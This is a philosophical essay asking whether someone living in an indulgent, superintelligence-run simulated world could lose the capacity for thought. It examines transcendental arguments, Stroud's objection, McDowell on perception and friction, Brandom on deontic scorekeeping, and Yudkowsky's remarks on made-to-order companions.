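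The student by the lamp is in a better position because he follows the reasoning and so can be certain that he thinks. The transcendental response uses this certainty to conclude that he is not the victim, since the victim does not think. The philosopher Michael McKinsey argued in 1991 that if thoughts depended on surroundings in this way, people could discover facts about their surroundings just by reflecting on their own thoughts, which he found absurd. Defenders of the response have to accept this result or explain why it does not follow. McKinsey's objection is a stronger challenge to premise 1 than Descartes' certainty is.

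Descartes may seem to offer a further argument that thinking could exist without a world, since he can doubt that there are any bodies but not that he is thinking. He leaves this open in the second meditation, and argues that mind and body are really distinct only in the sixth. Antoine Arnauld, one of his first critics, replied with an example from geometry. A man who hasn't learnt the proof of Pythagoras' theorem can doubt the theorem while being certain that a triangle is right-angled, but the theorem must hold for every right-angled triangle. Likewise, someone can be certain of his thoughts and doubt the world even if thoughts cannot exist without a world.

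The remark about heat is harder to answer, because a bare feeling of warmth might not need to be about anything. If so, the woman might still feel warm even if premise 1 is true, which would make premise 3 false.

### Stroud's objection

Barry Stroud's 1968 article "Transcendental Arguments" persuaded many philosophers that such arguments prove less than they are meant to. One of his targets was P. F. Strawson, who argued that we think of the world as containing objects in a single space and time. According to Strawson, this requires us to be able to recognise an object as one we saw before, which involves treating objects as things that continue to exist when nobody perceives them. He concluded that they do continue to exist. Stroud answered that a sceptic can grant everything except this last step, because thinking this way only requires people to believe, for example, that a boat is still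 there overnight, and that belief could be false.

The lecture handout *Part II Metaphysics* argues that Strawson needs the further claim that when our best tests for recognising an object are satisfied, we know that objects continue to exist unperceived. Stroud calls the strengthened premise a "verification principle", because it implies that if people can meaningfully think something, they can find out whether it is true. Anyone who accepts such a principle can use it against the sceptic directly, without the rest of Strawson's argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that idealism, which leaves no gap between how the world is and how we take it to be, would also make the argument redundant.

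Schüz, in *Rehabilitating Transcendental Arguments*, calls this the substitution objection. Whenever someone claims that a fact about the world makes thought possible, a critic can reply that believing in that fact is enough. Schüz reports a consensus that the objection defeats ambitious arguments about the world and leaves only moderate ones about belief. Schüz disagrees and argues that Stroud's position faces its own dilemma.

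The objection applies easily to the woman in the house by the sea. If thinking requires only the belief that there are boats and other people, she seems to meet the requirement. A similar problem arises for Donald Davidson, who argued that nobody could have thoughts without sharing a world with other thinkers, because their responses help determine what the thoughts are about. As the Encyclopedia notes, a critic can reply that the responses of mindless robots would serve the same purpose. The woman's simulated brother might be such a robot.

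But the substitution works less well when the question is where mental content comes from. A belief in boats is already about boats, so it is circular to explain how any state of the woman's brain comes to be about boats by saying that she believes in them. Stroud's objection is therefore stronger against replies to Cartesian doubt than against an answer to the Kantian question. Contact with the world may still not be the right answer, since innate ideas or the internal organisation of the brain might supply content instead.

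Stroud later made the challenge more general. He was puzzled by how anyone could show that thought requires facts that seem to have nothing to do with it, such as the existence of objects in space. A proof would need what he called a "bridge of necessity" from the mind to the world. Critics have pointed out that Stroud accepts necessary connections between one way of thinking and another without explaining why those are easier to establish. That complaint is fair, but defenders of premise 1 still have to explain why thought needs a world.

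The other half of Stroud's objection is that a transcendental argument is redundant if a theory of content already refutes the sceptic. This is a problem for a philosopher who wants to refute the sceptic with a transcendental argument, but not for the essay. The essay takes the external world for granted, including the clinic and the machines, and examines what a theory of content implies about the woman lying there. If the theory is true, premise 1 is true, whether or not anybody needed a further argument against the sceptic.

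Many philosophers have responded to Stroud by claiming less, and their remaining arguments are too weak to support premise 1. Stroud himself allowed that some beliefs, such as the belief in lasting objects, might be indispensable, so that nobody could find them false without giving up belief altogether. Those beliefs might still be untrue, so a philosopher could answer the sceptic in this way and still think that the woman has a full mental life. Others treat the conclusion of a transcendental argument as the best explanation of how thought is possible, not as something that strictly follows. This is also too weak, because wings are the best explanation of how a gull flies, but a balloon flies without them. If Schüz is right about the consensus, most philosophers who use transcendental arguments are not committed to the essay's conclusion.

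### Running the argument backwards

The three premises imply that the occupant has no mind, so anyone who is sure that she has one must reject at least one premise. The essay's author expects such a reader to reject premise 1, and with it the transcendental response. But the reader has to reject premise 1 only if she accepts the other two.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a reader is 95 per cent sure that the occupant goes on thinking, and 90 per cent sure of each of premises 2 and 3. Premise 1 can then be true only if the occupant has no mind (5 per cent), premise 2 is false (10 per cent), or premise 3 is false (10 per cent). So the reader should give premise 1 a probability of at most 25 per cent. Another reader, who is 80 per cent sure of premise 1 and agrees about the other two, should think it at least 60 per cent likely that the occupant has no mind.

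Giving up premise 2 instead may not save premise 1. A reader might say that the woman's simulated boats are real enough to think about, but then the victim's fire would presumably be real enough too, and premise 1 would also be false. A reader who rejects premise 2 because of the woman's memories avoids this problem, since the victim in the void has no past. But that reason doesn't apply to people born inside the simulation.

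The occupant jokes with her brother and her brain looks healthy. Doctors rely on signs like these to judge whether a patient is conscious, and the signs have a good record, but only with people who have lived in the ordinary world. Nobody has ever examined a lifelong occupant, so it is unclear how reliably the signs show that she has a mind.

Many readers will also imagine standing at her window, with the surf below and the smell of salt, and find it obvious that she enjoys it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the thoughts in the imagined scene are the reader's own. People can picture their own funerals in detail too, but that doesn't show they will be conscious at them.

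The reversal resembles G. E. Moore's reply to scepticism. Moore said he was more certain that he knew his pencil existed than of any philosophical principle that implied otherwise. Many philosophers find this reasonable. But the reversal starts from a less secure verdict, because Moore could see his pencil, while nobody has met a fully immersed person.

Philosophers routinely test theories of thought by asking whether their implications for strange cases are believable, and it is hard to believe that a healthy brain in rich, responsive surroundings has no mind. This is some evidence against premise 1, and a reader with no independent reason to accept the premise should reject it. McDowell and Brandom each offer such a reason, based on how thought works in ordinary life.

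## Thought as dependent on perceiving and acting: McDowell

Premise 1 is that a being in the position of the demon's victim has no mental content. John McDowell supports it with an account of ordinary seeing. He holds that people can think about the world only because they can sometimes perceive how things are and act on them. On this view, a being that could do neither would have no thoughts, not even false ones.

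Conant calls the worry behind this Kantian. In a lecture published in Willaschek's *Reason and Nature* (2000), McDowell asks how thinking can be about reality at all, so that the way things are makes it correct or incorrect. He suspects that many philosophers who feel this difficulty mistake it for the problem of finding secure foundations for their knowledge, while taking for granted that their beliefs are about something.

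### Taking in a fact

Suppose a woman on a quay sees that the tide is out. Many accounts divide this into two steps. Light from the mud produces an experience in her, and the experience then gives her evidence about the harbour. On these accounts, she could have had the same experience with no mud there. McDowell thinks this division makes it mysterious how her thoughts can be about the harbour at all.

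On his account, she brings to the quay the concepts she learnt with her language. She exercises them when she judges that the tide is out, and she is responsible for that judgement because she could have withheld it. If she merely looks, the sight of the mud brings the same concepts into play without her deciding to use them. McDowell says that how things look is "not up to one". Commenting on this in the same volume, Stefan Heßbrüggen-Walter imagines a film hero so well trained in martial arts that the mere presence of a villain sets off his moves.

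The woman looks and takes in *that the tide is out*. She could judge the same thing, and it is also how things are in the harbour. So when seeing goes well, the content of her experience is the fact itself, with no inner picture in between, and that fact is her reason for believing that the tide is out. McDowell says much less about action, but the essay draws the parallel. If a woman intends to paint her door white and succeeds, what she intended and what she has brought about are the same thing, namely that the door is white.

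In fog, the woman on the quay might mistake wet sand for water. On McDowell's account, this is a failure of her capacity to see how things are, which works on clearer days. Only someone who can read Greek can misread a Greek word. Likewise, a being that could never see how anything is would have no capacity that could fail, so nothing that happened inside it would count as an illusion.

The argument depends on whether "could" refers to a capacity or an opportunity. A swimmer stranded in a desert can still swim but has no opportunity to. The demon's victim seems to be in the same position, because if his brain is just like the woman's, he would presumably see the tide as soon as somebody gave him a body and stood him on the quay. To answer this objection, McDowell has to show that the capacity to take in facts doesn't belong to the brain alone.

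### The frog and the moving speck

McDowell (2002) argues for this in *The Content of Perceptual Experience*, first published in 1994, by discussing a 1959 study, "What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain". The philosopher Daniel Dennett preferred to say that the eye tells the frog, rather than the frog's brain. McDowell replies that the eye tells the frog nothing. It passes signals to the part of the nervous system that controls movement. Scientists describe these signals as messages because that helps them understand the machinery, but the signals mean nothing to the machinery itself.

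The frog, however, does find things out about its pond. Biologists can work out what it learns by watching how it lives, which McDowell describes as "more or less competently inhabiting an environment", and asking what a creature would need to learn to live that well. They can also examine its eyes and ask what such eyes would allow it to learn. A frog's eyes react to any small moving speck, so although someone who has only watched frogs may say that they see bugs, McDowell thinks a frog learns at most that something bug-like is in a certain place. This is good enough in a normal pond, where the specks are usually bugs.

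McDowell uses this case to separate two kinds of explanation. An enabling explanation describes the machinery that makes something possible, while a constitutive explanation describes what the thing consists in. The muscles in a chess player's arm enable her to castle, but castling consists in making a certain move under the rules of a game. If she moved her arm the same way over an empty table, she would not be castling. A frog's nerves enable it to learn where the specks are, but the learning consists in the frog being in touch with the specks as an animal that lives among them. Without such surroundings, its nerves might fire as before, but it would learn nothing.

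This gives McDowell an answer about the swimmer. Her ability to swim is an ability to deal with water, and she still has it in the desert because she acquired it in water. The demon's victim has never had surroundings. But McDowell can't require every creature to have succeeded before. A young frog that has never caught anything presumably sees its first fly, perhaps because it belongs to a species that lives by catching flies. The victim, whom the demon conjured up in a void, has no such ancestry either, but the woman in the clinic does.

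### Vats of glass and bone

McDowell then turns to brains in vats, which are imaginary brains that a scientist keeps alive outside the body and supplies with the usual signals. The philosopher John Searle once said that all of us are brains in vats, since a skull is a vat of bone. McDowell agrees that our brains are in vats and concludes that we are not our brains. A brain, he says, knows and understands nothing, wherever it is. The one who thinks is the person, who lives among other things and deals with them. So if a brain in a laboratory goes through the same motions as a thinking person's brain, that alone gives no reason to suppose that a mind is present. (He adds that memory might make a difference if the brain once had a body.)

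Most people will want to reply that it must at least *seem* to the brain that it is thinking. McDowell answers that one might as well suppose that things seem a certain way to an electronic calculator. This comparison will persuade only those who already agree with him. A brain's activity is far more complicated than a calculator's, and anyone who thinks the right organisation is enough for experience has a reason to treat the two differently.

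McDowell's deeper reason is that the brain is what Dennett called a "syntactic engine", which responds to the structure of its signals and never to what they mean. He concludes that the brain's workings can't be what meaning consists in. But a whole can have properties that its parts lack. No molecule of water is wet, and perhaps no part of a brain handles meanings even though the organised whole does. McDowell would say that the whole brain is still only a mechanism responding to nerve signals, and that we can bring flies into an account of the frog only by describing it in its pond. This is a good reason to mention the pond when explaining what the frog sees, but a weaker reason to deny that a brain without a pond has any inner life.

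McDowell's conclusion about the vat is also more cautious than premise 1. He concludes that the brain's activity gives no ground for supposing there is a mind, which is weaker than saying there is none. The stronger claim follows only if having a mind consists partly in contact with surroundings. The frog example makes this plausible for perception, but the essay needs it to be true of every kind of thought.

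### Seeing a cat that is not there

Hallucination is an obvious difficulty for the view that experience can consist in taking in a fact, because someone who hallucinates takes in no such fact and may notice no difference. McDowell addresses such cases in "Singular Thought and the Extent of Inner Space" (1986). Conant explains in *Resolute Disjunctivism* (2025) that the paper criticises a "fully Cartesian picture", in which a person's inner life takes place in a self-contained realm that is transparent to introspection, and the rest of the world becomes correspondingly hard to reach. McDowell argues that this picture has a more serious problem than its supporters realise, because if the inner realm is self-contained, it is unclear what entitles them to say that anything in it even seems to be the case.

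*Singular Thought and Cartesian Philosophy* (2010) illustrates his alternative with a cat called Marco. When Marco's owner sees him and thinks "This cat is black", Marco himself is part of what the owner thinks. If the owner takes LSD and only seems to see Marco, the same words express no thought about that cat. Seeing and hallucinating therefore have no content in common, even if the owner can't tell them apart. This is a form of disjunctivism, named for its claim that an experience either reveals a fact or only seems to.

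The chapter questions whether this helps against scepticism. In *Thought Without Illusion*, Aasen attacks a related consequence, that people can suffer illusions of thought. Marco's owner would believe he was thinking about a particular cat when there was no such thought for him to have.

Even if McDowell is right about such illusions, they are far from cognitive euthanasia. On LSD, the owner can still think that there is some cat or other in the room, or that he has taken too much. He lacks only the thoughts that require Marco to be there. If the woman in the clinic merely lacked objects for her thoughts about "this boat", she could still believe that some boats are green. The essay needs the argument about capacities to show that she has no thoughts at all.

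Wright (2008) observes that McDowell nowhere seriously challenges the idea that an experience can be a perfect counterfeit of perception. Dreaming of a fire can be just like sitting by one, and philosophers usually assume that the same is true of a brain in a vat. This seems to conflict with McDowell's remark about the calculator, but the two are consistent if only someone who can perceive can have the counterfeit. Gilbert Ryle similarly pointed out that there can be false coins only where there are genuine ones. If so, a brain that has never had a body could not dream of a fire as a man who has sat by many can, because it would have no perceptions to counterfeit.

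### What the "spinning in a void" was

The essay warns that the thoughts of someone in a personal simulated world could become a "frictionless spinning in the void". McDowell used almost the same words in *Mind and World* (1994), but he was writing about a philosophical theory of how ordinary people think.

McDowell describes philosophers as alternating between two mistakes. The first, which Wilfrid Sellars called the Myth of the Given, is the idea that raw sensations, with no conceptual content, can serve as reasons for beliefs. McDowell agrees with Sellars that they can't. A dent in a wax tablet may be evidence for someone who knows what made it, but on its own it doesn't support one conclusion over another.

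Donald Davidson avoids this mistake by holding that only a belief can be a reason for another belief. Sensations cause beliefs but do not justify them, and a person tests each belief by how well it fits her other beliefs. McDowell thinks this coherentism goes too far the other way. If nothing outside a person's thinking can give her a reason to change her mind, her thinking is no longer answerable to the world, and it is hard to see how it could be about the world. This is what he means by frictionless spinning. He takes it as obvious that people, Davidson included, do think about the world, so a theory that implies otherwise must have left something out.

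McDowell's remedy is that experience already has conceptual content. Pietroski's *Critical Notice* (1996) says that McDowell finds this idea in Kant, "or perhaps in Strawson's Kant". The woman on the quay sees *that* the tide is out, so what she sees can be a reason for her belief. That reason comes from outside her thinking because how the tide looks isn't up to her. McDowell uses "friction" to mean this constraint by facts.

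Several critics doubt that the remedy is necessary. Brandom accepts that facts both cause and justify what people say they observe, and asks why McDowell insists on an experience in between. In the lecture that Willaschek published, McDowell replies that he isn't putting anything in between. When all goes well, having the experience just is having the fact available. He thinks Brandom's question assumes that a person's mental life goes on in some part of her. McDowell rejects both Descartes's view that this part is immaterial and the view, now held by many philosophers, that it is the brain. A man can become an uncle because of events in another city, and being an uncle has little to do with what he is in himself. McDowell thinks being in touch with facts is different, because it belongs to the essence of the mental.

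In *No Experience Necessary* (2000), Brandom attributes three empiricist claims to *Mind and World*, one about knowledge, one about what gives concepts their content, and one about experience as the "tribunal" to which thinking is answerable. The essay needs a claim about content. Someone could reject that claim and still agree that people need their eyes to know some things, such as whether the tide is out.

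In his defence, Davidson thinks that the usual causes of a belief help to determine what it is about, so his theory doesn't leave out people's surroundings. McDowell complains in the lecture that Davidson never explains why it seems so natural that thought must answer to experience. That complaint is fair, but an incomplete explanation may still be correct. If Davidson is right, a brain in a vat might have largely true beliefs about the electronics that feed it. This doesn't reassure McDowell, because it would leave people less sure of what they believe.

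Kelly (2001), in *The Non-conceptual Content of Perceptual Experience*, examines McDowell's debate with Christopher Peacocke about whether experience has to be conceptual. One argument against McDowell is that people can see far more shades of colour than they have concepts for. McDowell replies that someone looking at a shade can think of it as "that shade". Kelly agrees with Peacocke that perceptual content is non-conceptual, but thinks the debate has put too much weight on fine detail. The outcome makes little difference to premise 1, because a shade must be there for someone to see it, even if she has no word for it.

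### Whether the tide is in

The woman in the house by the sea wakes one morning and wonders whether she can walk across the sand to the chapel. She hasn't asked for any particular tide. She goes to the window hoping for sand but sees water up to the steps, so she has to give up the belief that she can walk across.

This looks like friction. What she saw was not up to her, and it gave her a reason to change her mind. She is perfectly comfortable, and could have the tide changed if she liked, but neither of these things alters what she found when she looked. (It is a further question whether a simulated tide is a fact she can take in.)

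Suppose next that she orders a high tide every morning. She still has to look to find out whether it has come. Making something happen doesn't stop it from being a fact. A man who runs his own bath can still see that it is full, and he would be wrong to think it empty. Her order also leaves many details open, such as how many gulls are on the water and whether there is weed on the steps. Nobody has a wish about every such detail, so the machine must fill in the rest, even if only by predicting what would please her, and she can find out the result only by looking.

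Friction disappears only if the world follows her *judgements*. If she judges that the tide is in, for example, the machine brings it in because she judged so. The boat that turned green because she called it green was another example.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list doesn't match the basket, the shopper has made a mistake in his shopping, but if the detective's notes don't match it, the mistake is in the notes. If the groceries changed to match whatever the detective wrote, his notes would no longer be a record. In the same way, if the boat always turned whatever colour the woman said it was, her remarks would work as orders, and she could never be wrong about its colour. McDowell's account gives good reason to doubt that someone whose judgements all worked like this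 would be judging at all.

The future Elmore describes, in which reality would be whatever the user said it was, comes close to this. But it does so only for the things the user mentions, and the woman says nothing about most of what she sees in a day. The machine also couldn't let her decide everything, because it has to show her something before she can form a view about it. Her first glance at the bay therefore always shows her something she didn't decide.

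So an indulgent world may contain plenty of friction in McDowell's sense. In his account, failures of perception and action depend on successes, but he never says that successes must be hard to achieve. If the woman can really see and sail a simulated boat, she succeeds more often than most sailors. If she can't, she never succeeds at sailing, and the superintelligence wouldn't help her by adding storms. She could therefore be deprived of thought by her isolation, but not by her comfort.

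The essay blurs the difference between being comfortable and not perceiving when it describes life in a pleasure palace as a dream to float through. Floating suggests ease, but the trouble with a dream is that the dreamer isn't perceiving anything, even in a nightmare full of hardship. Someone lying in a warm bath faces no hardship but still feels real water.

### An environment and a world

The imagined frog whose food flies into its mouth seems to support the essay here. One of McDowell's two ways of working out what a frog learns is to ask what it needs to learn to live as it does. This frog doesn't need to know where the flies are, so by this method we would have no reason to say that it learns where they are. Perhaps a woman whose every need is met is in the same position.

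But McDowell doesn't think that human perception is tied to need in this way. In *Mind and World*, he borrows Hans-Georg Gadamer's distinction between an animal's environment and the human world. An animal's biological needs shape its life, and its surroundings matter to it as problems and opportunities. People have these needs too, but they can stand back from them and take an interest in how things are. The woman can count the gulls for no reason, or wonder whether the harbour wall is older than the chapel. If she never needed anything again, she might have more time for this.

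The contrast therefore loosens the connection between thought and struggle, but not the one between thought and facts, because someone who stands back from her needs in order to see how things are must still have something to look at. In his paper about the frog, McDowell says that having a mind involves living competently in an environment. But he adds that what people perceive and think makes sense only as part of a distinctively human life, and competence in such a life includes much that has nothing to do with survival, such as working out the age of a wall.

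According to McDowell, who follows Gadamer here, people have a world, and not just an environment like the frog's, because they have learnt a language. Nobody is born able to give and weigh reasons, but this becomes second nature to a child who grows up among people who do it. A girl on the quay learns what "low tide" means from people who can see the same mud and who correct her when she gets it wrong. The woman in the clinic learnt it the same way long ago, but her companions in the house by the sea never correct her.

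## Thought as dependent on answering to other people: Brandom

Robert Brandom, McDowell's colleague at the University of Pittsburgh, holds that correction by other people is part of what thinking is. He set out his theory in *Making It Explicit* (1994), gave a shorter version in *Articulating Reasons* (2000), and developed it through a reading of Hegel in *A Spirit of Trust* (2019). On his account, a belief is a standing that a person has among other people, more like a debt than a headache. A man whom the demon created alone in a void would have no such standing, so he would believe nothing. This supports premise 1 without relying on McDowell's account of seeing.

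### Keeping score

Brandom uses the example of a parrot that squawks "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may pick out red things as reliably as a child does, but it doesn't understand the word, because it doesn't grasp what follows from calling something red or what that rules out. A child who calls a ball red knows that the ball is coloured and that it isn't green.

Brandom concludes that the content of a claim consists in what follows from it and what it excludes. In *Précis of A Spirit of Trust*, Brandom (2020) gives the example of a rodent, which must be a vertebrate and can't be a reptile. A confused visitor to a zoo can still call one animal both a rodent and a reptile, but she can't be *entitled* to both claims. If she calls it a reptile, she is also *committed* to its being a vertebrate, even if she denies that it is one.

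Being committed to a claim means being answerable for it, and being entitled to it means having a right to make it. Someone may have that right because she has looked, because a reliable person told her, or because nobody has yet given a reason for doubt. In *Action, Norms, and Practical Reasoning*, Brandom describes conversation as "deontic scorekeeping", where "deontic" means concerned with duties and permissions. Each speaker keeps track of what everyone is committed to and entitled to, and the significance of a remark is how it changes these scores. Two people's scores can differ because there is no official score.

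Suppose that, years before she enters the clinic, the woman is packing a suitcase with her real brother. She says that an olive shirt on the bed is red. This commits her to its being red, and her brother can also hold her to its being coloured and not green. She lets him repeat the claim on her authority, and accepts that she must defend it if he doubts it.

He says the shirt is olive, which commits him to its being green and so not red. On his score, she has lost her entitlement to her claim, at least for now. He must also defend his own claim if she asks. But he asks first, so she owes him a reason. She says it looked red last night. He reminds her the bedside lamp has a red shade, so her reason no longer supports her claim. She carries the shirt to the window, sees that it is olive and takes back what she said. If she has told a friend that she is bringing something red to wear, she has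 to take that back too.

### The same exchange with an obliging companion

In the house by the sea, the woman has the same conversation with her brother's likeness. She says the shirt is red. He says it looks olive to him and asks why she thinks otherwise. She says it just is red, and he agrees. A real brother sometimes gives in like this because he is tired or hungry, but the likeness does so every time, and only because she has repeated herself.

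The practice fails when she owes him a reason, because he excuses her before she has given any. If he always does this, she never really owed him a reason, and so her first remark didn't commit her to anything either. Similarly, if a man promises his wife that he will be home by six, but she releases him whenever he would rather be late, his "I promise" soon expresses only what he feels like doing at the moment.

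This also damages the meanings of her words. Suppose she calls the shirt red on Monday and green on Tuesday, and the likeness accepts both remarks and would even accept that the shirt was both colours at once. In their conversations, "red" then no longer rules out "green". By Brandom's standard it has stopped meaning red, and her use of it is no better than the parrot's squawk. The essay similarly argues that giving and asking for reasons requires people to give up claims they have no right to, and that maximally indulgent companions would never make them do so.

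The woman might try to correct herself, since she remembers what she said on Monday. In a well-known argument about the limits of self-correction, in section 258 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines someone who writes "S" in a diary whenever he has a certain sensation. The diarist can't define "S" in other words, so he can only concentrate on the sensation and try to remember it. When he later wonders whether he is having the same sensation again, he has only his impression to go by. Whatever seems right to him will be right, and Wittgenstein says this only means that we can't talk about "right" here. Brandom reaches a similar conclusion in *The Allegory of Mastery*, a lecture on Hegel. He argues that if there is no difference between how someone takes things to be and how they are, then that person isn't taking them to be any way at all.

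But unlike the diarist, the woman can take the shirt to the window and find that she was wrong, as long as it stays olive. Wittgenstein's argument requires a difference between seeming right and being right, and philosophers disagree about whether other people must supply it. Saul Kripke argued in 1982 that, for Wittgenstein, only a community could supply it. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker replied that someone alone on an island could follow rules and break them.

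Brandom thinks that both things and people have to constrain a thinker. In the lecture, he illustrates how things do this with the example of someone who identifies oaks by their leaves and expects oak bark to tan leather. If she finds that the bark works only when the tree is old enough, she has to revise her idea of an oak, which then includes something she learnt from the trees. In an indulgent world, the bark would work whenever she expected it to, so her idea of an oak would never improve.

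Brandom uses the example of a coin to explain the part other people play. A person can decide whether to call the coin copper, but not what its being copper implies, which he thinks is up to the community that uses the word. He is surely right that it isn't up to her, but it is less clear that the community must still exist. The last speaker of a dying language can use one of its words wrongly even though nobody is left to notice. So the woman's words might keep the meanings she learnt in town, at least for a while, however her companions behave.

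### Recognition from someone unable to refuse it

The lecture is mainly about a story in Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807). Each of two beings wants everything to be just what he takes it to be. They can't both have this, so they fight, and one submits to save his life. The winner becomes the Master and the loser his Servant. According to Brandom, the Servant no longer has a view of his own, because things are for him whatever they are for the Master.

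The Master has made his own position worthless. He is the Master only because the Servant recognises him as one, but he holds that the Servant's opinion counts for nothing. Brandom compares him to a celebrity who despises the people whose admiration alone makes him one.

Brandom contrasts this with wanting to be a good chess player. A woman can choose whom to count as good. Joining them will be easy but won't mean much if she counts everyone who knows the rules, while it would be a real achievement if she counts only grandmasters. But she can't choose whether the people she respects will respect her play in return. Brandom thinks a person gains a sound standing of this kind only through mutual recognition.

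The occupant of the house by the sea need not share the Master's contempt. She may sincerely admire a simulated grandmaster who comes to tea, and recognise his authority to judge her chess. But if he calls her a fine player however badly she plays, he never uses that authority. His respect depends on her wishes too, so she learns nothing about her chess from it.

She also resembles the Master in being spared work. A superintelligence does for her in the house by the sea what the Servant does for the Master. The Servant fetches and cooks the Master's food, so the Master never meets the resistance of things. Brandom says that this leaves the Master even less in touch with that resistance than a hungry animal, which has to find its own food. The Servants do learn from it, and so they are the ones who carry human history forward.

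The story gives the essay only limited support, however. Brandom's Master misunderstands himself and depends on the person he looks down on, but he can still think. Brandom says the Master acquires a genuine, though defective, standing. Elsewhere in the lecture, he says that a consciousness that took whatever seemed right to it to be right would not have attitudes with definite content. These remarks are consistent if no master has ever been as independent as he believed. A Roman landowner had neighbours who disputed his boundaries, and his dinner sometimes burnt. A superintelligence could bring the Master much closer to the independence he wanted, and he might then really have no thoughts.

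### Whether a simulated companion could argue back

Brandom's theory doesn't require thinkers to be biological. A machine that makes claims, defends them and holds others to theirs is taking part in the practice as much as anyone. So the brother's likeness could be a partner even though he is simulated. If the superintelligence made him care about the colour of the shirt, and refuse to give way until he heard a good reason, the woman would have someone to answer to. On Brandom's account, unlike McDowell's, comfort threatens her thinking if it means that everyone agrees with her.

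Enthusiasts for personal simulated worlds could therefore answer Brandom by making the companions less obliging. The essay's objection that Descartes' hallucinations would then have to count too is weaker here, because the two cases can differ on Brandom's theory. If the demon only produces images and voices, as a film does, nobody is keeping score. If the demon argued in earnest with Descartes through his imaginary friends, he would have a partner without knowing it, and premise 1 would be false of him. The essay rules this out by supposing that he never converses with her. So a follower of Brandom can accept premise 1 for a solitary victim and reject premise 2 for any woman whose simulated companions argue back.

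Flatterers who know better are a harder case. To withdraw an objection at the right moment, a companion may need to know that the shirt is olive and that the woman is wrong about it. A king whose courtiers knowingly praise his terrible poems still has beliefs, since he mistakenly believes that the poems are good. Similarly, a superintelligence that humoured the woman would still keep an honest private score, which would record her commitment to something false.

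Brandom could reply that noting a mistake in private isn't the same as holding someone to account for it. That's true, but he also explains a speaker's commitments partly by what scorekeepers attribute to her, and even a secret scorekeeper attributes them. Cognitive euthanasia is more plausible if the companions are sincere and have no view apart from the user's. The engineer in Elmore's anecdote seems to have imagined such companions, since he expected the likeness to want whatever the user wanted.

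### How much disagreement would be enough

Brandom doesn't say how often people must contradict one another. Most conversation is agreement, and a couple who have agreed about their garden for thirty years can still think about it, provided each would object if the other gave cause. Two inspectors might each have approved a hundred sound bridges, one after testing the bolts and the other without leaving the car. Their records would be identical, but only the first would have noticed a loose bolt. Likewise, a transcript of the woman's conversations might not show whether her brother's likeness was a real partner, because that depends on what the likeness would have said if she had been wrong.

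This is why it doesn't help her to order quarrels that end the way she prefers. She could instead order a brother who won't give way. She wouldn't control his verdicts, just as a pupil who hires her own tutor still gets some of her sums wrong. But she could replace him the first time he annoyed her. People in ordinary life also drop their critics, though they usually can't replace everyone they know overnight.

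The companion wouldn't have to be stubborn about everything. Because the content of each claim depends on its connections with others, someone who held the woman to what she said about tides would also constrain her use of "water", "deep" and "morning". Her words for her own merits might have less protection. If everyone in the village called her kind whatever she did, "kind" might stop ruling anything out, while "boat" kept its meaning. So if Brandom is right, an indulgent world might deprive its occupant of thoughts about some subjects long before others. (Experiments on flattering chatbots measure something else, namely how flattery affects the judgement of people who can still think.)

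### Companions made to order

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, discussed companions of this kind in *Interpersonal Entanglement* (2009). He was responding to a chat-channel joke that living in a volcano lair with "catgirls" would be a vast improvement for most people. Yudkowsky uses "catgirl" for any made-to-order romantic partner without feelings or awareness. He thinks such partners are a bad idea. A friend once told him that he wanted to spend a million years with catgirls, and proposed altering his own brain if he got bored. Two years later, the friend had changed his mind.

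Yudkowsky objects that love between people may be the most complicated thing they do. It involves kindness, negotiation and sometimes outwitting each other, and sympathy makes each partner's feelings depend on the other's. Replacing it with something simpler would simplify the most intricate part of human life. He admits that there is a real problem, because men and women did not evolve to make each other happy, but he finds it sad to imagine them retreating to opposite sides of the galaxy with their ideal artificial partners. He would prefer small changes to people's desires and behaviour, and guesses that these could remove 90 per cent of the needless frustration while still leaving everyone to love "someone who isn't tailored to your desires". But he can't show that this preference should bind people who don't share it.

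Yudkowsky's worry is about the value of a life, and he assumes that the man in the volcano lair goes on thinking. He objects to a companion with no inner life, whereas on Brandom's theory such a companion might be adequate if it could argue and be held to what it said. A companion with rich feelings but no independent opinions would not be. To satisfy both, a designer would have to make a companion that was conscious and willing to disagree, but Yudkowsky says that creating conscious beings to staff a volcano lair would raise further objections.

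A reader replied to Yudkowsky that the companions he imagined were too easy. The reader pointed out that a chess computer plays to win, and that the world's best player might find it more interesting than any human opponent. This is a fair answer to the complaint about simplicity, but it only partly meets Brandom's demand. A chess program can defeat the woman without her having to explain why she thought her sacrifice was sound. She also needs an opponent who will go over the game with her and tell her when her explanation is wrong.

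### Sharing a world

The superintelligence could put several real people in one simulated world instead of designing better companions. Brandom's theory doesn't require many. In *Making It Explicit*, he builds the practice out of pairs of people who keep score on each other, and he doesn't think the majority is always right. So the woman and her real brother, sharing the house by the sea, might be enough.

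Their company would make the world less indulgent, whatever the superintelligence intended. If she says the boat is green and he says it is blue, it can't change colour to suit them both. The superintelligence could show her a green boat and him a blue one, but they would soon notice that they disagreed. To prevent this, it would have to alter what each heard the other say, so that he said "blue" and she heard "green", and each would then be living in a separate simulated world that only seemed to be shared.

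A shared world therefore meets Brandom's demand only if people receive one another's words unaltered. It would also bring back some of the frustrations a personal world was meant to remove, since her brother might dislike her cooking or decide to move out. Occupants could reduce these frustrations by choosing like-minded neighbours. On Brandom's view this would probably be harmless, because even members of a sect correct one another when they misread a text or add up a bill wrongly.

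### Objections to the theory itself

The whole argument assumes that Brandom is right about content, and many philosophers think he isn't. John MacFarlane, a former student of his, questions the starting point in *Pragmatism and Inferentialism*. Brandom argues that an account of what words mean must be judged by how people use them, and he takes this as a reason to explain meaning by inference. MacFarlane replies that it gives no reason to prefer this to the more usual approach, which explains a sentence's meaning by the conditions under which it would be true. Someone who takes the usual approach can agree that use matters and still say that "the shirt is red" rules out "the shirt is green" because of what the two sentences mean, rather than explaining their meanings by what they rule out. An obliging brother who accepted both would then be making a mistake about colours, and the woman's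 words would keep their meanings.

Brandom compares commitment and entitlement to obligation and permission. In *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, Laurier (2009) argues that this comparison can't be right, and doubts that commitment in Brandom's sense is a matter of what anyone ought to do. If he is correct, it is less obvious that a person needs others to hold her to her commitments. Her beliefs could have consequences, as a set of axioms does, without anybody demanding that she accept those consequences.

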